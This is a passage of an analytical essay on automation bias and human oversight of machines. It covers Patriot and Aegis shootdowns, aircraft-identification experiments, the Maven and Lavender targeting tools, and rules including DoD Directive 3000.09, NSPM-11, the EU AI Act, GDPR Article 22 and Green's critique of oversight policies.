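People also made such mistakes when they were not relying on Patriot. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

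### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy gave people a larger part in the decision to fire. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's shipborne combat system. The two have much the same capabilities, and crews of both can identify radar tracks themselves or leave that to the computer. In its most automatic mode, either system will fire at anything that meets set conditions unless somebody stops it.

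The Army and Navy used similar air-defense systems differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors helped identify a track, and they could do so manually even when the system was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned crews that IFF equipment might well be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at anything that did not reply.

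The manual also required the crew to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short. With one minute to decide about the Tornado, a crew following the Navy's more sceptical instructions might have fired too. The mode mattered less than one might expect in the Army as well, since in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot.

A disaster also occurred under the Navy's approach. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off nearby. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported it as a military aircraft that was descending. The ship shot the plane down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

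The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier. The Navy's investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

It is unclear whether the crew distrusted Aegis. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that they rejected the information from Aegis, while the 2024 report, which shares an author with it, says only that they did not seem to recognise it. Training sailors to trust Aegis more would help if the crew rejected correct information, but if they misread it, a clearer display of whether an aircraft is climbing would probably help more.

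Two accidents fifteen years apart cannot show whether the Army or the Navy had the safer approach, partly because a ship at sea faces different traffic from a battery beside an airbase. But the *Vincennes* shows that giving people more of the work does not eliminate such errors.

### The aircraft identification experiment

Accident reports provide little evidence of how often people misjudge a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

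Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance was 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

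The curve shows how often people changed their minds, not whether the AI was right when they did. Someone who switches only 16% of the time may be good at recognizing sound advice or may ignore advice altogether. There are also few participants at the high end of the scale, since only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In a later version of the experiment, in May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an 8.3% chance of switching to its answer (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2% for the civilians (15.0 to 21.3). The study also reports a lower figure of 9% for civilians, but that is a share of 1,592 rounds, including many in which the AI was right.

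The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5%) than when it was not (4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible outside the experiment, but it could not help the cadets here because tested and untested advisers were wrong equally often.

Both groups supposedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds counted, that figure seems to include many in which the person had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

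The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but they differed from the civilians in other ways. They got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and took part three years later. The cadets were also not serving officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Paul Lushenko has studied what members of the US military think about AI, but asking officers whether they trust a system does not show whether they would notice its mistakes weeks into a war.

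### Software that recommends targets

Patriot helps crews defend against possible incoming attacks, but armies also use software to help decide what to attack. Ukraine uses Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva to combine information from battlefield sensors and produce recommendations. The US equivalent, the Maven Smart System, uses computer vision along with other data to help identify targets.

According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, one Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. They attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

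These figures measure speed, not how carefully officers check targets. Bloomberg reported rare evidence of that care in 2024, when a targeting officer in the same corps said he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target, down from two minutes. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow.

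Those numbers are too old to describe the system that US forces used against Iran, and *What is Human in Judgment?* gives no review times or error rates for that system. The older numbers do suggest how to use such software. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better judges than the AI. Soldiers who recognise tanks better than the software does could usefully search thousands of images with it, provided they had time to check its results properly.

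The most disputed system is Israel's Lavender. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers whom he did not name. They made several allegations about the war in Gaza:

- Lavender scored residents on how likely they were to belong to armed groups, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.
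- A check of a sample found that it was wrong about 10% of the time, and the army approved its use anyway.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

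Both sides therefore agree that the database exists and that analysts use it. The claims about the scoring, the error rate and the 20 seconds rest on anonymous testimony. *What is Human in Judgment?* says in a footnote, citing a later *Washington Post* report, that the early claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong, and that strikes reflected how much confidence commanders chose to require. But that study did not investigate Lavender, and neither the officers nor the military provided the records that could settle the matter.

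If the allegations are true, the review was short, but its bigger flaw was that it checked only whether the target was male. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 names. Nearly all the people wrongly listed would presumably be men, so this check would miss almost every mistake, even if it took 20 minutes. To catch these mistakes, a reviewer would need evidence that had not already gone into the score.

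It also matters who decided to accept the mistakes. An officer who trusts a doubtful name because a computer supplied it shows automation bias. If his commanders know that one name in ten is wrong and order him to proceed, he may not be biased, and training him to be more sceptical would change little. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes the same general point about procedures that direct soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

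Much can depend on the commander who orders a strike, as in a case the *New York Times* reported in 2025. In October 2023, Israeli intelligence used an AI tool that analysed phone calls to find the approximate location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strike killed him and, according to the monitoring group Airwars, more than 125 civilians. The tool apparently found the right man, but people decided to bomb a crowded area to kill him.

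### When waiting is the greater risk

After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the US Air Force tried to prevent more deaths by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. Hawley says the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came. If another had come, soldiers might have died because of the rule.

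Hawley accepts that defending against some attacks requires a high degree of automation. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, people who insist on approving each interception may be overwhelmed. On this argument, refusing to rely on the machine can be more dangerous than relying on it.

Suppose a symbol on the screen shows a missile, and the crew can fire at once or wait 20 seconds. If the object is really an aircraft, firing at once kills the two people in it, while waiting lets the computer correct itself nine times in ten. If it is a missile, it will kill four people on the ground unless the battery stops it. The battery stops 90% of missiles if it fires at once and 60% if it waits. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile. The expected deaths are:

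Fire at once: 2(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p*

Wait: 0.2(1 − *p*) + 1.6*p*

Waiting is better than firing at once if *p* is below 60%, and worse if *p* is above it. When *p* is 20%, firing at once leads to 1.68 deaths on average and waiting leads to 0.48. When *p* is 90%, firing at once leads to 0.56 and waiting leads to 1.46.

The crew can't tell *p* from the screen, because it depends on what else is in the sky. It may be close to 100% during a barrage, when friendly aircraft are out of the way, but in March 2003 the sky over Kuwait was full of coalition aircraft. Patriot's designers had borrowed its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where misidentification was much less likely. Hawley thinks the mode suited Safeguard, but that the Army never fully understood how different Patriot's surroundings were.

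This is a good reason to let commanders turn automatic fire on for a barrage and off afterwards. They would also have to make sure everyone knew which mode the weapons were in, as the order about the launchers shows.

Much of the work needed for human oversight has to happen before a war. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper about military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and recommends certifying systems before the government awards a contract. The 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado by a US Patriot battery partly supports this argument, because the Patriot crew could not narrow the criteria their computer used to classify targets. But the Army could have loaded the missing identification friend or foe (IFF) codes and warned crews about misclassification without redesigning the system.

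The argument from speed is weaker for most targeting. An army may have only minutes to attack a mobile launcher, but a suspected militant asleep at home will usually still be there an hour later. An army can reply that targets move, and that destroying them sooner protects its own soldiers. That is a good reason to find targets faster, but it seldom justifies checking them for only a few seconds.

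### The five views on two cases

The five views set different conditions for relying on Patriot as the Army used it in Iraq and on a list of suspected militants like the one the Israeli officers described.

| View | Patriot is warranted if | The list is warranted if |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | It saves more lives than it costs | For the same military gain, it causes fewer wrongful deaths than analysts would without it |
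| Trust and reliability | Crews know which classifications to doubt | Officers know its error rate and which names to doubt |
| Personal autonomy | Crews keep the skill and judgement to question a symbol | Analysts still weigh the evidence themselves |
| Power and exit | Aircrews have safe routes, and someone outside the battery can stop a shot | Someone independent can remove a name |
| Limits on delegation | A person really decides before it fires at anything that may have people in it | It only advises a person who really decides |

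People who hold the different views can nearly agree that relying on Patriot against ballistic missiles was warranted. It worked, crews had good evidence that it did, and nobody could have done the job by hand. People who would never let a machine decide to kill have little reason to object when it destroys a missile. On the cost-benefit view, the answer also depends on what the nine missiles would have hit, but preventing four deaths would have been enough to outweigh the three deaths.

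Reliance on Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles was unwarranted by nearly every standard. Crews trusted it because the Army had told them to, although tests had revealed the fault. They followed drills instead of using their own judgement. The Tornado's crew had no protection if their transponder failed, and the person who approved the shot had only a symbol on which to base the decision. The benefits of relying on Patriot could still have outweighed the risks if an Iraqi attack on the radars had seemed likely beforehand. Judging this would require knowing what intelligence the Army had and how many real missiles narrower criteria would have missed.

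Opinions about the list depend much more on disputed facts. If the Israeli military's description is accurate and analysts examine every target independently, none of the five views gives a strong reason to object to the database itself. If the officers' description is accurate, defenders of autonomy, of protection from arbitrary power and of limits on delegation would all condemn the list. The trust view gives a less obvious answer, because calibrating trust can help a commander predict how many mistakes to expect but not decide how many are acceptable. An army that knows one name in ten is wrong, and attacks anyway, may trust its list exactly as much as the list deserves.

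Much of this could be settled with data on how long reviews lasted, what evidence reviewers saw, how often they rejected a name, how many mistakes analysts made without the list, and how many strikes would never have happened without it. An army could find most of that data in its own logs.

The logs would not end every disagreement. They might show that the list made fewer mistakes than analysts did, but that reviewers approved nearly every name within seconds. Someone who cared only about harms and benefits would then use the list, provided the army made no more strikes than before. Someone who thinks a person must really decide would still object. The army could answer that objection by giving reviewers an hour for each name, if it was willing to attack fewer people.

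## Laws and military rules on reliance

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, sets no minimum time for human reviewers to consider each target. The department first issued the directive in 2012. As of 2016, Congress had passed no law on such weapons, and some analysts treated the directive as national policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

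### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The department does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for missing a chance to clarify the phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the wording had not changed since 2012 and had been central to the US position at the United Nations. American diplomats have defended the vagueness there, arguing that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation.

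They have a point, since a crew has less time to think about a ballistic missile than about a parked lorry. But the phrase doesn't require anyone to approve a strike. The captain who sent a drone over a valley to destroy any rocket launcher it found might satisfy it by choosing the valley and the hours carefully. Her drone would count as autonomous because she named only a general type of target and left the drone to select the specific launchers. If she had picked out a particular group of launchers and left the drone only to time its shots, it would have been semi-autonomous.

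Three senior officials must approve an autonomous drone like hers before formal development and again before the forces receive it. They check that its design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. The drone needs a new review if its software, its targets or the place where the army uses it changes substantially. This rule is meant to prevent mistakes like the one Hawley described, when the Army took Patriot's automatic mode from a system built for much emptier skies.

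Most of the directive applies the view that trust should match reliability. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators must learn what a system can't do, and its controls must show clearly what it is doing and how to switch functions on and off. These requirements address much of what went wrong with the Patriot missile system in 2003.

Testing may not be able to provide the confidence the department wants. In Iraq, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. To show with 95% confidence that a new system does better, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights past it without a mistake. Hardly any test programme could run that many, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulations and war. The department requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, but it defines minimising failure as reducing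 unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This is a cost-benefit standard that doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

The directive also has large exceptions. The senior officials don't review semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment rather than people. Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt from this review, though the military would still have to test it and train its crews. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. And because the directive covers only weapon systems, it probably leaves out separate software that recommends targets, so an officer who approves 80 recommendations an hour may be relying on a machine in a way that the directive barely regulates.

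### The American changes of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need only an update, though people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

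The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or substantially alter it without the government's approval. Agencies must speed up buying from several vendors as well, because the White House blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

This is a sensible way to stop a supplier from switching something off mid-battle. It does less to limit the powers that remained in the dispute with Anthropic, since a supplier can still shape a model while training it or decline to sell the next one. The memorandum also protects only one side of the relationship. Agencies must respect the constitutional rights of American citizens, but under a closing clause no one gains a new right that a court could enforce, so someone whom a system wrongly flags is no better able to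 contest it than before.

The Pentagon had also changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says that a person currently initiates an action, but the new doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the doctrine warns against depending too much on AI output without human control.

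A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true now, since the doctrine describes a possible future. But if the armed forces let machines start the actions and have people only watch, the vigilance research Bainbridge cited suggests that those people will soon stop noticing rare events. A written warning about over-dependence won't make them better at watching.

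### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement through which states have restricted mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. A 2025 draft by the convention's expert group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording adds "control" to the American phrase but is about as flexible.

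The group finished its draft in early September 2026. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report based on three sources, describes how the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on the last day getting provisions removed. They struck out requirements that AI systems work "predictably" and "reliably", that ethical considerations be taken into account, and that a person check AI-identified military targets before an attack. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

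The requirement to check targets would have limited what armies may delegate, while the two adverbs came from the view about trust and reliability. An army could reasonably object to the requirement, because if it applied to every target, a crew facing a barrage of ballistic missiles would have to check each one while others landed. But negotiators could have exempted missile defences, much as the Pentagon exempts them from senior review. It is harder to see why an army would object to promising that its weapons will be reliable. It might worry that an enemy would use a vague word to condemn any weapon that failed, but the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI already include reliability.

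The convention's review conference considered the draft in November and ended on the 21st. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to agree to negotiate a treaty, but they did not. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian objections about procedure had forced organisers to cancel several meetings earlier in the week.

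The main parties want quite different things:

- **The United States and Russia** oppose binding rules, as does Israel. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough.
- **China** has said since 2018 that it favours a ban, but on a very narrow class of weapons. In its working papers, an unacceptable weapon must be lethal, act without people throughout, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and go on learning by itself. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that.
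- **The Red Cross** wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.
- **Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** proposed formal negotiations on binding prohibitions and restrictions. About 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

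Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the coalition Stop Killer Robots takes a position close to the Red Cross's, but would also prohibit any weapon that people can't meaningfully control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of such control could help define that phrase. Yet a prohibition on targeting people would be much easier to enforce, because an inspector could check what a weapon's software recognises as a target, whereas the quality of control depends on what a captain knew at a particular time.

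The ban would also fit the philosophical objections to delegation better than most alternatives, because it would let a machine destroy a missile or an unmanned vehicle but not decide that someone should die. It would not protect people inside aircraft and tanks, however. Both victims of the Tornado shootdown died because a computer classified their aircraft as an object.

Supporters of a treaty could go ahead without the states that oppose it. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel mines. Talks under the same convention had disappointed them, and in 1997 most countries banned the mines in a separate treaty. Several of the largest military powers never joined, though the ban still made mines less respectable. The ban's weakness became clear when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty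 from the start, since states would be giving up weapons they expect their enemies to use.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law covers people who take a machine's advice much more fully, but the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act can cover a program that ranks welfare claimants for investigation, but not one that ranks suspected militants for an army.

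Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires makers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

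An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 14 comes closer than most laws to the standard of Lee and See. It requires specificity as well as general caution, because an overseer who understands a system's limits should know where to doubt it. But people who are aware of automation bias can still give in to it. The Pakistani doctors who followed planted errors had just taken a 20-hour course on AI. Article 14 also does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes, so a company could supply the training, the warning and the stop button without finding out whether they work.

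The article is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. If each person wrongly confirmed 40% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 16%. The real figure would be higher, because a stranger who closely resembles the suspect will tend to fool both people.

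Overseers must also be free not to use the system at all, but this freedom helps little if the organisation has no alternative. If a bank's staff have never judged a loan without a score, full authority to ignore the score won't give them another way to decide.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

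The article therefore limits delegation, and the right to contest a decision also meets one of the tests about power. The word "solely" is its weak point, because a lender could avoid the article by having an employee press a button after each refusal. In guidance against this, European data protection authorities said the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

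A German case closed another loophole in the article. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied the score and lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case.

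The judges worried that applicants would be left with a gap in protection if only the bank counted as making a decision. They could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the number. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a phone contract costing €10 a month, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the system actually used on their data.

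SCHUFA matters well beyond lending because the court looked at how people use a recommendation, regardless of who formally decides. That is the right thing to look at, but it is hard to measure. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of every 1,000 applicants with poor scores. If its staff would refuse 900 of the same applicants after reading their files without the scores, perhaps because most also have low incomes or unpaid debts, the bank may hardly rely on the scores. If they would refuse only 300, at least 650 people were refused loans because of the scores. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but a regulator could tell them apart by having loan officers judge a sample of files with the scores hidden.

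The right to contest a decision also helps catch errors that Article 14 relies on the overseer to notice. An employee who reviews 200 refusals a day may not notice that one applicant's record contains a namesake's debt, but the applicant will if she sees the record, and she has a strong reason to complain. The employee then has to check only one specific claim, which is much easier. However, the right only helps people who know about it and have the time and confidence to use it.

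### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that are solely automated, some insist that officials keep their discretion and some call for meaningful human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

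1. These policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people usually can't do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight nonetheless reassures the public and the courts, so agencies can adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too flawed to use.
4. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.
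5. Oversight rules can therefore legitimise bad systems without making them safer.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the third step. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. He couldn't examine how it worked because that was a trade secret. The court let judges keep using such scores if they treated them as one factor among others and received written warnings about the scores' limitations. It accepted the program because judges kept their discretion, though nobody had shown that judges could tell which scores were wrong.

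The second step needs qualification. People miss many errors, but in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis they improved on the AI when they were better at the task than it was. An agency might well gain from oversight if its officials have evidence that the program lacks. Green's argument is strongest where officials see only the program's output, or where the program is usually better than they are.

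The best defence of oversight rules is that they do more than catch errors. Requiring an official to look at each case also limits how many cases the government can get wrong in a week. Australia learned this from its Robodebt scheme. Welfare staff had checked discrepancies between benefit claims and tax records by hand, at a rate of about 20,000 a year. From 2016 the government automated most of the work and at one point sent out about 20,000 letters a week, many demanding money that people did not owe. It eventually repaid or cancelled unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. The earlier staff were not especially vigilant, but they could ask employers for payslips, and there were too few of them to make so many mistakes. Oversight rules also identify someone applicants can call, and courts can enforce them.

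Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify doing so and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Second, the public must be able to review that justification, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Green's proposal is better because it puts the burden of proof on the agency. Article 14 requires an overseer to stay alert to automation bias, whereas Green would require the agency to find out beforehand how often its overseers succumb to it. The agency could test them on old cases with known errors planted among them. If they accepted 40% of the wrong recommendations, reminding them to be careful would no longer be enough.

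The proposal has drawbacks. Studies large enough to give a clear answer are expensive, and a small town that wants software to schedule building inspections can hardly run one. Agencies might also commission studies designed to support their plans. A strict burden of proof could protect a worse procedure merely because it is older, since nobody has ever required a parole board to show that its members can recognise their own mistakes. It would be fairer to hold the existing procedure to the same standard, and to demand the most evidence where a mistake would deprive someone of their liberty or income. Armies would find the second stage hardest, because they can't publish how their targeting software works without revealing it to the enemy. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could review the evidence, though the people most likely to be on the target list would have no vote.

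### The rules compared

| Rule or proposal | What it requires | Of whom | Test it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that allow "appropriate" human judgement; realistic testing; senior review of some | US military developers and commanders | Trust and reliability |
| NSPM-11 | AI that no supplier can disable or substantially alter without approval | US security agencies | Power and exit |
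| Red Cross proposal | No unpredictable autonomous weapons, and none that target people | States that join a treaty | Trust and reliability; limits on delegation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can understand, overrule and stop | Makers, with trained overseers supplied by users | Trust and reliability |
| Data protection, Article 22 | No significant decision by automation alone, with exceptions; human review on request in many cases | Organisations that decide, and those whose scores others follow | Limits on delegation; power and exit |
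| Green's proposal | Evidence that the system and its oversight work; public approval | Government agencies | Trust and reliability; power and exit |

None of these rules requires an organisation to keep staff who can do the work without the machine, whereas US airlines must train pilots to fly by hand. The nearest European equivalent for finance is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to have a plan for leaving any supplier of computing services that support their critical functions. A bank can comply by arranging to move its credit scoring to another company, even if none of its staff could assess a loan.
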